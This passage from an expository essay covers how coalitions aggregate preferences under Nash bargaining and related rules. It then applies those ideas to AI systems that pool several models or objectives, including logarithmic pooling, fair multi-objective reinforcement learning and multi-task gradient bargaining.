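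Weighted sums combine in the same way. Relative utilitarianism doesn't if the partnership rescales the couple's total as though it were one person's utility. Suppose one plan gives Alice and Bob 1 each and Carol nothing, and the other gives Carol 1 and the couple nothing. If all three are separate partners, the first plan wins by 2 to 1, but if the partnership rescales the couple's total of 2 down to 1, the plans tie.

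The maximin rule needs no weights, because the smallest gain in the partnership is the same however we group the partners. But the partners can apply it only if they can compare their gains.

Groups that use Epstein and Segal's quadratic rule combine less well. With λ at 1/2, a couple prefers gains of 0.5 each, which score 0.75, to gains of 0.85 and 0.2, which score 0.72. Suppose Carol joins them and gains 1 under either plan. If we extend the rule to three people by including a product for every pair, the equal plan scores 3.25 and the unequal plan scores 3.32. The three-person partnership therefore prefers the unequal plan, even though the couple prefers the equal one and Carol is indifferent. This happens because the rule multiplies Carol's gain by the couple's total, which is larger under the unequal plan.

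### When two people bargain as one

Even with geometric means, the grouping matters if the partners don't adjust the weights. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have a dollar to divide, get nothing if they fail to agree, and value each cent equally. If they bargain as three people, the Nash solution gives each of them 1/3. If Alice and Bob bargain as one party and split their share equally, the pair and Carol each get half the dollar. Alice and Bob then get 1/4 each, which is 1/12 of a dollar less than they would get by bargaining separately.

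Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that people can do worse by bargaining as a group, which economists call the joint-bargaining paradox. Dharan, Guru and Sun (2023), in *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining*, compare it to a merger between firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. The merged firms can earn lower profits while their competitors' profits rise.

Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, treat a group as an institution whose preferences combine those of its members. One of their axioms is that if a group's members are all alike, one of them can bargain for the rest. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007) set out this axiom in detail in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*. If Alice represents the couple, Bob must get whatever she gets, so Carol loses two cents for each cent Alice wins.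 The Nash solution then maximises a(1 − 2a), where a is Alice's share, so a is 1/4.

In general, if there are p parties, a member of a party of c people gets 1/(pc) of the dollar. If nine people out of ten unite against the tenth, each of the nine gets 1/18 instead of 1/10, and the tenth gets half. This result doesn't depend on one formula, since Bergantiños and colleagues show that five other solutions, which economists proposed for a wider class of games with groups, all give the same division in bargaining problems.

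*Bargaining among groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2010) describes a family of solutions in which a group of c people has bargaining power proportional to c^α, for some constant α ≥ 0. The table shows how these solutions divide the dollar when Alice and Bob form a group.

| α | Alice and Bob each get | Carol gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 cents | 50.0 cents |
| 1/2 | 29.3 cents | 41.4 cents |
| 1 | 33.3 cents | 33.3 cents |
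| 2 | 40.0 cents | 20.0 cents |

How people are grouped matters unless α is 1. People lose by joining a group when α is below 1 and gain when it is above 1.

Chae and Heidhues explain the paradox by saying that Alice and Bob trade two "rights to talk" for one. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) makes this idea precise with a bargaining game. In each round, a random member of each group makes a proposal to the rest of the group. If every group approves its own member's proposal, a random draw picks one for the other groups to accept or reject. In an earlier version of the game, every group had the same chance in the draw, but in the new version a group's chance is proportional to its size, so everyone is equally likely to have their proposal put to the other groups.

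He tests this on an example in which smaller groups can also earn something. Two people can earn 1 each alone and only 2 together, because they can't rely on each other's private information. A third person can earn about 2.69 alone or 3.875 with either of the first two, and all three can earn about 5.19 together. If everyone bargains separately, each of the first two expects 1.135. If those two bargain as a group, each expects 1.125 under the old draw and 1.167 under the new one.

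But weighting groups by size rewards people for recruiting members who contribute nothing. Suppose two people can share a dollar only if both agree, so each gets half. One of them then forms a group with a third person whose agreement nobody needs. Vidal-Puga's formula gives the recruiter 7/12 of the dollar, the recruit 1/12, and the other person only 1/3. He defends this by arguing that a member who adds nothing to what a group can earn may still add to its bargaining power. Even so, someone who could easily recruit such members would have good reason to do it.

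Whether to count groups or people also depends on how the groups formed. Vidal-Puga thinks giving each group an equal chance describes bargaining well when the groups are outside anyone's control, as when countries negotiate tariffs. If people can choose their groups, any α other than 1 gives them a reason to merge or split up.

Joining can also help for reasons unrelated to these weights. Chae and Heidhues's *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining* considers two separate markets, each with one buyer and one seller, such as a cable company and a broadcaster. If the two buyers or the two sellers combine, their bargaining power can increase.

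### One number per outcome is not enough

So far the couple has given the partnership a score for each complete plan, including any lotteries in it. It would be simpler if the couple could send one number for each outcome, as an expected-utility maximiser can. The partnership could then calculate the couple's score for any lottery by averaging those numbers, weighted by probability.

A fair couple can't do this. Suppose there are three outcomes that give Alice and Bob gains of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and Carol doesn't care which they get. The couple's scores, the geometric means of these gains, are 0, 0 and 0.4. If the partnership values a gamble at its average score, a fair toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is worth 0, so it picks (0.4, 0.4). But Alice and Bob would both prefer the toss, which gives each of them an expected gain of 0.5.

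Different numbers wouldn't help, because the couple ranks the toss above both of its results, and no average can reproduce that.

To avoid the mistake, the partnership has to average each member's utilities before it combines them. If the three outcomes have probabilities p, q and r, the couple's score for the lottery is

√((p + 0.4r)(q + 0.4r))

The partnership can calculate this if it knows what each outcome is worth to Alice and to Bob separately. Otherwise it has to ask the couple to score each complete lottery. So if a large organisation's departments report only one number per outcome, it will sometimes choose a plan that everyone in a department likes less than an available alternative.

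### Bargaining with a group that breaks the axiom

Nash's theorem doesn't cover Carol's negotiations with a fair couple, because it assumes that each bargainer maximises expected utility and the couple doesn't. The couple's ranking of lotteries also doesn't determine a unique formula for its score. The product ab and its square root give the same ranking, but multiplying them by Carol's gain leads to different splits. The square root gives Carol half the dollar, while the plain product restores the equal split of 1/3 each. Nash's scale invariance doesn't remove this difference, because it covers multiplying a score by a positive constant but not squaring it.

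*On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra, 1992) defines a version of the solution that uses only the parties' rankings. Let px be the lottery that gives agreement x with probability p and disagreement otherwise. An agreement y is a solution if, for every alternative x and every p, whenever either party prefers px to y, the other finds py at least as good as x. That is, if one party is willing to risk a breakdown to get x, the other is willing to run the same risk to keep y.

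Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are about to agree on 1/3 of the dollar each, and Carol demands half. She prefers a 70 per cent chance of half the dollar, worth 0.35 to her, to a certain 1/3. If the couple refuses at the same risk, Alice and Bob each have a 70 per cent chance of 1/3, worth about 0.23, which is less than the 1/4 each would get by giving in. The couple gives in, so 1/3 each is not a solution. When Alice and Bob get 1/4 each and Carol gets 1/2, neither side can make a demand that the other would yield to.

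This agrees with the square root, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the parties' scores shrink in proportion when an agreement becomes less likely, so that px scores p × g₁(x) for one party and p × g₂(x) for the other. The first party will press for x against y if p is above g₁(y)/g₁(x). The other will stand firm if p is at least g₂(x)/g₂(y). The agreement y survives if the first of these fractions is no smaller than the other, which means that

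g₁(y) × g₂(y) ≥ g₁(x) × g₂(x)

The solution therefore maximises the product of the two scores, provided that each score shrinks in proportion to the chance of agreement. The couple's score must then be the square root of the product of Alice's and Bob's expected gains. When the chance of agreement halves, both gains halve, so their product falls to a quarter and its square root falls to a half. This makes the couple exactly as cautious about a breakdown as either member would be alone, so it gains nothing from having two members.

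When the bargainers maximise expected utility, this definition gives the ordinary Nash solution. Rubinstein and colleagues characterise it with revised versions of Nash's axioms and extend it to a family of other preferences. Some restriction is necessary, as shown by a case in which the couple keeps part of its gains after talks with Carol fail. Suppose a breakdown leaves Alice with a gain of 1 and the other two with nothing, and only three agreements are possible.

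| Agreement | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 9 | 1.2 |
| Y | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The couple ranks these by the product of its members' gains, so it likes X best and Z least, while Carol has the opposite ranking.

- If they are about to agree on X, Carol can demand Y at a 32 per cent chance of success, worth 1.28 to her. The couple's product for a 32 per cent chance of X is 2.88, which is less than the 3 it gets from Y, so it gives in.
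- If they are about to agree on Y, she can demand Z at a 45 per cent chance, worth 4.5 to her. The couple's product for standing firm is about 0.86, which is less than the 1 it gets from Z, so it gives in again.
- If they are about to agree on Z, the couple can demand X at an 11.5 per cent chance, which has a product of 1.035. Carol's expected gain from standing firm is 1.15, less than the 1.2 she gets from X, so she gives in.

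No agreement survives. The calculation above no longer applies, because a breakdown wipes out Bob's gain but only part of Alice's, so the couple's score doesn't shrink in proportion. Economists have continued to work on these conditions. Grant and Kajii, in *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory*, describe the solution in terms of numerical utilities again, and *Existence and uniqueness of ordinal Nash outcomes* (2000) examines when a solution exists and when there is only one.

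### What a group has if talks fail

A person has one disagreement point, but a couple has at least two possible ones. Alice and Bob could measure their gains from what each would have if they split up, or from what each would have if they stayed together without Carol.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol would each have nothing on their own. If only Alice and Bob worked together, Alice would earn 40 cents and Bob 10, and Alice couldn't transfer any of her share to Bob. If all three worked together, they would have a dollar to divide freely.

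If the couple acts as one party and measures its score from the split, the fallback without Carol scores √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. The partnership might treat this number like any other disagreement utility and maximise

(√(ab) − 0.2) × c

This gives Alice and Bob 35 cents each and Carol 30. The couple's score rises from 0.2 to 0.35, but Alice is worse off than if the talks had failed. Multiplying out the brackets gives the nested product, √(ab) × c, and an extra term, −0.2c. The partnership's score is no longer a weighted geometric mean of three people's gains, and it no longer protects each of them from a loss.

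If we instead subtract each person's fallback from their own share before multiplying, everyone gains. The dollar exceeds the couple's combined fallback by 50 cents. If the couple still counts as one party, Alice and Bob each get 12.5 cents of that surplus and Carol gets 25, for totals of 52.5, 22.5 and 25 cents. Scores therefore combine neatly if everyone measures gains from the same event, here the failure of the talks with Carol. But Alice and Bob may have used a different starting point when they bargained with each other, and they would have to give it up.

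A third approach keeps the three as individuals and treats what the couple could do without Carol as a limit on the agreement. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) subtracts what each person would get alone, as Nash did, and also requires the agreement to respect what each smaller group could achieve, without subtracting that amount. Suppose Alice and Bob could earn 50 cents without Carol and divide it freely. The ordinary Nash solution already gives them about 67 cents between them, so their alternative makes no difference. If they could earn 80 cents, the limit would matter, and the shares would be 40, 40 and 20. Subtracting the 80 cents first and dividing the rest equally would leave Carol with less than 7.

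Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, define a similar solution as the agreement in the core with the largest product of payoffs. The core is the set of agreements that no smaller group could improve on by itself, and it can be empty. For example, if any two of the three partners could earn 80 cents together, a stable agreement would have to give every pair at least 80 cents, which would take at least $1.20 in total. In a later version of their paper, Ray and Vohra (2025) write that there is still no widely applicable account of how people divide a surplus when smaller groups among them have alternatives.

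### Aggregation without expected utility

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that both the members and the group maximise expected utility, so it doesn't apply to a partnership that has a fair couple as a member. Researchers have asked how much of the theorem still holds without that assumption.

In *Social Aggregation Without the Expected Utility Hypothesis*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Mongin look for groups that respect unanimous preferences both before and after uncertainty is resolved. The paper proves three impossibility results for cases where people have their own probabilities, which may differ. For cases where everyone shares the same objective probabilities, it identifies exactly which ways of valuing lotteries let a group meet both requirements. Zuber (2015) revisits Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to the independence axiom.

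Even when people agree on the probabilities, their preferences can't always be aggregated. In one alternative to expected utility, people hold a set of probabilities and judge each option by whichever of them makes it look worst. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* shows that aggregation is impossible in this model even if everyone holds the same set.

A bet shows how the Pareto principle can conflict with judging by the worst case. Suppose a ball is either red or green, and Alice and Bob know only that the chance of red is between 10 and 90 per cent. Alice gets a prize worth 1 if the ball is red, and Bob gets it if it is green. Judging by the worst case, each is indifferent between this bet and a certain 0.1. By the Pareto principle, the couple must then be indifferent between the bet and a certain 0.1 for each of them. But the couple is certain to win one prize,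 so if it judged the total by the worst case, as its members judge their own prospects, it would value the bet at 1 and the alternative at 0.2.

Some theorems derive a sum without assuming expected utility. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) does this for populations of varying size, using dominance conditions. Dominance usually means that one lottery is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good however the chance event turns out. This condition looks weaker than independence, but it rules out a preference for the coin toss. If the arbitrator is indifferent about who gets the item, the toss's result is exactly as good as giving the item directly to the first agent, whether the coin lands heads or tails. By dominance, the toss is therefore no better than giving that agent the item directly.

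*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2016) uses a single ranking of individual prospects for comparisons both within one life and between different people. A group can use such a ranking by judging each option as though the group had an equal chance of being each member. If there is one item and two members, the group then has a 50 per cent chance of getting the item whether the arbitrator tosses a coin or gives it directly to one member. It is therefore indifferent between the two, even if its attitude to risk violates independence. So someone who wants to value fair chances has to reject dominance and this form of impartiality as well as the independence axiom.

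### Consistency across coalitions

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, start with the combining itself. They consider a rule that gives every possible coalition, from single members up to the whole group, a von Neumann-Morgenstern ranking of the options. They assume that everybody agrees on at least one comparison, and they call the rule consistent if it meets two requirements for any coalitions A and B with no members in common:

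- If A and B both find one option at least as good as another, so does the combined coalition.
- If, in addition, one of them strictly prefers it, so does the combined coalition.

This condition, also known as extended Pareto, applies the ordinary Pareto principle to coalitions instead of individual people. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove that, if the members' preferences are varied enough, every coalition must rank the options by a weighted average of its members' utilities, and each member's weight is the same in every coalition.

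We can picture the proof with a triangle that has Alice, Bob and Carol at its corners. Each pair's combined preferences are a point on the side between them, and its position shows how much weight each of the two has. When Carol joins Alice and Bob, the group's preferences lie on the line from Carol's corner to that pair's point. The result must be the same whichever pair combines first, so the three lines drawn this way must meet at one point. By Ceva's theorem, the points on any two sides then determine the point on the third. For example, if Alice and Bob have equal weight, and so do Bob and Carol, then Alice and Carol must have equal weight too.

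The proof fails if the members' preferences all lie on a single line, because then there is no triangle. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi give an example of a rule for combining members at 0, 1/2 and 1. The rule puts the coalition of the first two at 1/4 and the coalition of the last two at 3/4, with equal weights in both cases. It puts the coalition of the two extreme members at 3/8, where the member at 0 has 5/3 times the weight of the member at 1. All three together are at 7/16. Each coalition's position lies between those of its parts, so the rule is consistent, but no fixed weights can reproduce it.

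Dropping the second requirement allows one more kind of rule, in which members have ranks as well as weights. A coalition then averages the utilities of its highest-ranking members and ignores everyone else. An example is a firm where junior partners decide only when no senior partner is present.

Under fixed weights, a coalition's weight is the sum of its members' weights, so if each person has weight one, Alice and Bob together have weight two when they combine with Carol. If every merger instead gave both sides equal weight, Carol would have half the total weight if Alice and Bob combined first, and Alice would have half if Bob and Carol combined first. The ranking for all three would then depend on the order in which they combined.

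A consistent rule doesn't have to sum utilities if coalitions can violate the independence axiom. If a plan raises the product of Alice's and Bob's gains and also raises Carol's gain, it raises the product of all three, so the Nash product is consistent across coalitions too. Requiring every coalition to have von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences excludes it.

### Which composites are coherent

If a partnership respects the preferences of its parties, one fair couple within it is enough to make it break the independence axiom. Suppose a decision affects only whether Alice or Bob gets a single item. Carol is indifferent, so the partnership follows the couple and strictly prefers a coin toss to giving the item to either of them outright. This happens even if the partnership adds the couple's score to Carol's utility. A composite agent can therefore be coherent in the strict sense only if every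 group inside it is, or if it sometimes overrides one of those groups. The partnership that chose (0.4, 0.4) satisfied independence by overriding the couple, which left both Alice and Bob with lower expected utility.

The reverse doesn't hold, since Alice and Bob each satisfy the axiom and the couple still breaks it. Composites that use weighted sums with fixed weights at every level are coherent in the strict sense. Composites that contain fair groups can be coherent in the weaker sense, as long as the whole composite keeps to one plan. It isn't enough for each group to keep its own promises, because a partnership between Carol and the couple that bargains again whenever there is news is open to the same money pump as the couple was, even though Carol and the couple are each consistent.

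If the partners fix their weights in advance, they also have to decide whether all three set them together or the couple sets its own first. In the plan with California, Alice's weight was 2.9 times Bob's because she expected to gain much less than he did. Suppose the best plan with Carol gives Alice an expected gain of 0.78 and Bob 0.82. If all three set their weights together, Alice's weight will be only about 1.05 times Bob's. If the couple fixed its weights before meeting Carol and joins as a single party, Alice's weight will still be 2.9 times Bob's. Both partnerships are coherent in the strict sense, but the one that keeps the couple's earlier weights compensates Alice for a disadvantage she no longer has.

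## AI systems built from several models, modules or objectives

Developers often build an AI system from several models or train it on several objectives at once. Like Carol's partnership with the couple, such a system needs a rule for combining its members, and that rule determines whether the system can satisfy the independence axiom. Systems that pool their members' predictions by multiplying probabilities are equivalent to systems that take a weighted sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. Some systems with several objectives maximise a Nash product, and whether they break the axiom depends on whether they multiply before or after taking expectations.

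### Pooling probability distributions

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) describe an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. A language model fits this description because it gives a probability to every possible next word. They define member i's utility for outcome o as log Pᵢ(o), so a member gets more utility from outcomes it considers more likely. They chose the logarithm because developers train language models to maximize the log probability of the training text.

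They compare two ways of combining members with weights β₁, …, βₙ that add up to 1. The linear pool averages the members' probabilities:

P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o)

The logarithmic pool multiplies them, using the weights as exponents, and divides by a constant Z so that the results add up to 1:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Suppose two models predict how someone will travel to a conference, and we pool their predictions with equal weights. The last column gives the first model's expected utility when the outcome is drawn from that row's distribution.

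| Distribution | Train | Coach | Plane | First model's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.54 |
| Second model | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 | −1.07 |
| Linear pool | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.81 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.51 |

A member benefits from a pool if its expected utility is higher there than under its own distribution. By symmetry, both models benefit from the logarithmic pool and both lose from the linear one. Lee and colleagues express member i's gain as

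H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the pool departs from the member's own distribution and is never negative. A member therefore gains only if the pool's entropy is lower than that of its own distribution by more than the divergence. The logarithmic pool can meet this condition because it shifts probability towards outcomes to which every member assigns high probability.

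The linear pool never benefits one member without harming another. Its entropy is at least as large as the weighted average of the members' entropies, so the weighted average of their gains cannot be positive. Lee and colleagues compare this pool to picking a dictator at random. The random ballots in coalitional agency work the same way.

With only two outcomes, the logarithmic pool has the same limitation. Each member does best when the outcome it considers more likely is certain, but the pool's probabilities lie between those of the members. If one model gives rain a 60 per cent chance and the other gives it 90 per cent, a pool that weights them equally gives it about 79 per cent, so the first model gains and the second loses. If the models favour different outcomes, both lose.

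With three or more outcomes, Lee and colleagues prove that for any number of members there are distributions whose logarithmic pool benefits everyone. But some sets of members are so incompatible that every choice of positive weights leaves somebody worse off.

### Splitting members into sub-members

If a distribution gives every outcome some probability, we can write it as the logarithmic pool of two or more different distributions. We can also replace a member of a pool with sub-members that pool to the same distribution, and the whole pool stays the same if their weights add up to that member's weight. Weighted geometric means of people's gains combine in the same way.

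When a model benefits from joining a group, its own parts may not. Suppose the first travel model has two equally weighted parts. One gives the train 45 per cent and the coach 54, and the other gives the train 94 per cent and the coach 4. Pooling them gives the first model's distribution. When the first model joins the second, its expected utility rises from −0.54 to −0.51, but its first part's falls from −0.72 to −1.00 and its second part's from −0.25 to −0.42. Lee and colleagues prove in general that a member can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. An agreement that benefits every department in a company may therefore harm people within a department.

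They also show that if every member of a group strictly gains, the group's distribution can change slightly and still be the pool of some group whose members all strictly gain. But splitting an agent into near-copies of itself cannot create such a group.

### Why the logarithmic pool is not Nash bargaining

The logarithmic pool looks like the Nash product because it multiplies one term for each member. But it multiplies their probabilities for a single outcome, whereas the Nash product multiplies their expected gains from a whole lottery. If we take logarithms, the pool's score for an outcome is

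U(o) = β₁ log P₁(o) + … + βₙ log Pₙ(o)

Since log Pᵢ(o) is member i's utility, this rule is a weighted sum of the members' utilities with fixed weights. An agent that ranks lotteries by the expected value of U satisfies the independence axiom.

The single indivisible item shows the difference. Suppose one model gives the first agent a 90 per cent chance of getting it, and another gives the second agent a 90 per cent chance. An equal logarithmic pool gives each agent a 50 per cent chance, the same odds as the arbitrator's coin toss. But U is the same for both outcomes, so a ranking by expected U places the toss level with giving the item directly to either agent. If the first model's figure rises to 99 per cent, the pool gives the first agent a 77 per cent chance. The Nash solution would still give each a 50 per cent chance, because it does not depend on the scale of a member's utilities.

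The pool produces a distribution rather than choosing the outcome with the highest score. It maximises the expected value of U plus the entropy of the distribution. If we treat this total as the composite's ranking of complete lotteries, the composite prefers the toss and so breaks the axiom. However, a single agent with the same U and no members would toss the coin too, because the entropy term rewards unpredictability regardless of how the gains are divided.

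### How well the model fits real networks

Part of the framework closely fits modern networks. The last layer of a language model usually gives each possible word a score, and the network exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. If each score is a weighted sum of scores from several parts, the network is computing a logarithmic pool.

Treating predictions as preferences is harder to justify. In Lee and colleagues' framework, a model that predicts rain with 80 per cent confidence counts as better off if the chance of rain rises to 90 per cent. But if the model's distribution is only a forecast, then judged by that distribution, 90 per cent is a worse forecast, and any pooled distribution that differs from the model's counts as a mistake. The argument from training also applies best to a model that has only learned to predict text. Developers usually then train models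 on human ratings, which changes the objective.

The framework also covers only one step at a time, with a finite list of outcomes. Every distribution has many possible decompositions, so finding one doesn't show that a network contains those agents. Lee and colleagues make this point and present their work as a theoretical baseline, not as a way to identify parts of a particular model.

The same caution applies to their account of the "Waluigi effect", the claim that training a model to be helpful can make hostile behaviour easier to elicit. They prove that if a network gives more weight to a benevolent component while its overall output barely changes, it must either give more weight to an opposed component or take weight away from components similar to the benevolent one, because something has to cancel the extra benevolence. The result doesn't apply if training is allowed to change the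 output enough to reflect that benevolence.

### Two ways to apply the Nash product

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trying to earn as much reward as possible. The total reward from one run is its return. When there are several objectives, such as cost and speed or the interests of different people, each has its own reward, so a run has a separate return for each objective.

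Developers can apply the Nash product to these returns in two ways. With R₁ and R₂ as the returns, the agent can maximise

E[R₁] × E[R₂] or E[R₁ × R₂]

Researchers call the left-hand version the scalarised expected return and the right-hand version the expected scalarised return. Here the first is the product of the expected returns, and the second is the expected product of the returns.

Suppose the agent makes a single choice between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is the arbitrator's problem again, so an agent that maximises the product of expected returns tosses a fair coin, which violates the independence axiom. An agent that maximises the expected product is indifferent between tossing the coin and simply picking one of the rewards, because every policy has an expected product of 0.

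Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, add the option of giving each person slightly less than 0.5 for certain. The product of expected returns is still higher for the toss, but the expected product is higher for the certain option. Fan and colleagues prefer the expected product because they don't want to call a policy fair if every run is unfair. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) recommends scoring each run when individual runs matter, and scoring expected returns when the policy runs many times and the rewards add up.

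The exact formula also matters for the expected version. When there are two people, Fan and colleagues take the square root of the product of their returns. A certain return of 1 each then scores 1, while an even chance of 1.9 each or nothing scores 0.95. Without the square root, the gamble wins by about 1.8 to 1. Taking the square root doesn't change how options rank by the product of expected returns.

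*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with three actions, whose returns multiply to 9, 16 and 9. If we multiply the expected returns, an even mix of the first and third actions scores highest, at 25. If we multiply the returns within each run and then average, the middle action scores highest, at 16. Maximizing a weighted sum of the returns never selects the middle action, because one of the other two always has a higher sum.

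### Why repeated choices need memory

If the choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1) comes up twice, the agent can give each person a total of 1 by alternating. To do this, it has to remember who got the first reward, unless it can tell the two occasions apart in some other way. If it tosses a coin each time instead, half of its runs end in (2, 0) or (0, 2), so the expected product of the two totals is 1/2, compared with 1 for alternating. The product of the expected totals is 1 in both cases, so an agent that maximizes it gains nothing by remembering.

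Fan and colleagues show that the loss from not remembering past rewards grows with the number of people. In their example, one of n people gets a reward at random, and the agent then chooses one person to leave out and rewards everyone else. It scores 1 if it leaves out the person who already has a reward, so that everyone ends up with exactly one, and 0 otherwise. An agent that remembers who got the first reward always scores 1, while an agent that doesn't remember scores 1 with probability 1/n.

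*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing with a different measure, the generalised Gini function, which ranks the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight. If two objectives have earned 10 and 2 so far, and the agent can add 1 to either, it should help the one with 2. If the totals are reversed, it should help the other, although nothing else has changed. The Nash product gives the same result, since 10 × 3 is more than 11 × 2.

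Developers can give the agent this memory by including the running totals in its description of the current situation. Kim and colleagues then define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step raises the score of the totals. These increases add up to the final score, so maximising their sum is an ordinary problem with a single reward.

When an agent maximises the product of expected returns, the value of an action depends on what everyone expects from the whole policy, including situations the agent may never reach, just as the best fallback for Alice and Bob depended on California. Keeping running totals therefore doesn't reduce the problem to an ordinary one, so Kim and colleagues optimise the whole distribution of situations and actions that a policy produces. An agent that learns such a policy and sticks to it resembles the resolute couple. If it recalculated its policy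 whenever it got news, it would be open to money pumps.

Assuming a standard conjecture in computer science, Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can in general get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash score when each run is scored separately. In their proof, each step allocates one indivisible item, and allocating such items to maximise the Nash product is known to be hard. The product of expected returns can be maximised efficiently in small problems, because randomising makes the set of possible expected returns convex.

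### Bargaining over experiments and gradients

Machine-learning researchers have also used bargaining to share the burden of learning. Baek and Farias consider an algorithm that must try uncertain options to find out which work, as in a clinical trial that tests doses on several groups of patients. In their simplest example, groups A and B can both try option 1, and each also has a better option of its own. Group A loses less than group B by trying option 1. To minimise the total loss, the algorithm experiments only on group A, and group B benefits from the results without sharing the loss.

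The disagreement point is what each group would achieve by learning alone. Group A gains nothing from sharing, because it experiments as much as it would have alone, so the Nash product is zero. Baek and Farias prove that, under broad conditions, policies with the lowest total loss from experimenting leave some group with no gain in this way. They also design algorithms that reach the Nash solution, and show that with G groups these achieve at least on the order of 1/√G of the largest possible reduction in loss. In a case study of the blood thinner warfarin, whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between patients, the Nash solution spread the reductions more evenly across racial and age groups, with a slightly higher total loss.

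Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, apply the Nash solution to a network that learns several tasks at once. Training changes the network's parameters in small steps. For each task there is a gradient gᵢ, the direction that improves performance on the task fastest, and the gradients can conflict. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) sets out the method's equations. A task's utility from a step Δ is gᵢ·Δ, its approximate improvement, and the Nash solution is

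Δ = α₁g₁ + … + αₙgₙ, where αᵢ = 1/(gᵢ·Δ)

Each weight is 1 divided by that task's gain, as in Nash's original problem. If two gradients are at right angles and one is ten times as long as the other, adding them gives a step almost entirely in the direction of the longer one, while the Nash solution moves equally far along both. Another version gives the tasks unequal bargaining power by using different exponents in the product.

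Choosing between steps at random brings no benefit in this method. The disagreement point is no change, and the feasible steps form a ball around it. A random choice between two steps in the ball gives every task the same expected gain as the average of those steps, which is also in the ball. Maximising a weighted sum of the tasks' gains, with suitable fixed weights, could therefore produce any single step that the Nash solution selects. But the method calculates new weights at every step, so the training run as a whole needn't maximise any fixed weighted sum.

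*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equation to merge parts of a network. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and normally uses only a few for each input. The method combines the experts' parameters into a shared expert, treating the direction from the shared expert to each individual expert as that expert's gradient. The paper reports better results than earlier merging methods on language and image tasks, and applies the method to models with 14 and 16 billion parameters. These results are evidence that the Nash solution is a useful way to average parameters, but they don't show that it treats anyone fairly, because the experts' "utilities" are only distances moved in parameter space.

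### Experiments with fair reinforcement learning

Fan and colleagues tested an algorithm that remembers past rewards in two simulated worlds, averaging the results over 50 runs. In one, a taxi carries one passenger at a time, and each of its several routes is a separate objective. In the other, an agent collects gold, gems and swords. The algorithm had the highest Nash score in both. The best weighted sum they found had the lowest score in the taxi world, because no fixed weights made the taxi serve every route.

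Another experiment tested the effect of changing one reward's scale. With equal rewards, the agent that used a weighted sum tended to neglect swords. With a reward of 50 for each sword, it collected swords and ignored gems. The agent that used the Nash product collected about the same mix both times. This scale invariance is useful because developers often choose reward scales by guesswork.

Siddique and colleagues tried to make agents fairer after training, without changing their parameters. A separate network estimates how much each action would improve fairness given the rewards so far. The system adds these scores to the agent's own to adjust the probabilities of its actions, which gives the same kind of formula as a logarithmic pool. In one test, an agent harvested four crops that grow back at different speeds. The table shows the average results for PPO, a widely used training algorithm.

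| Agent | Total reward | Worst crop | Best crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the total | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Trained on the total, then adjusted | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Trained for fairness | 483 | 52 | 203 |

The adjustment increased the total but hardly helped the worst crop. Training for fairness helped the worst crop much more but reduced the total by almost a third. With another training algorithm, even training for fairness left the worst crop at zero. The adjustment worked better in a simulation of two endangered species, where the adjusted agents kept the populations most even and protected the smaller one best.

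Siddique and colleagues say that fairness requires scoring the expected returns, but their main theorem concerns the expected value of each run's score. The two differ whenever a policy is fair only on average. For a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1), with Gini weights of 2/3 on the lower return and 1/3 on the higher, the score of the expected returns is 1/2, while the expected score is 1/3. Their method therefore encourages fairness within each run, although they evaluated some of the results by averaging the returns before scoring them.

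Other researchers have worked on both approaches. *FairDICE* (2025) learns from a fixed dataset and maximises measures of expected returns, including the Nash product. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the Gini function. Kim and colleagues combine the approaches by scoring each run in several ways, taking the expectation of each score, and applying a further function to those expectations. A formula like Saito's, which values both fair chances and fair results, fits this pattern if its measure of inequality is smooth.

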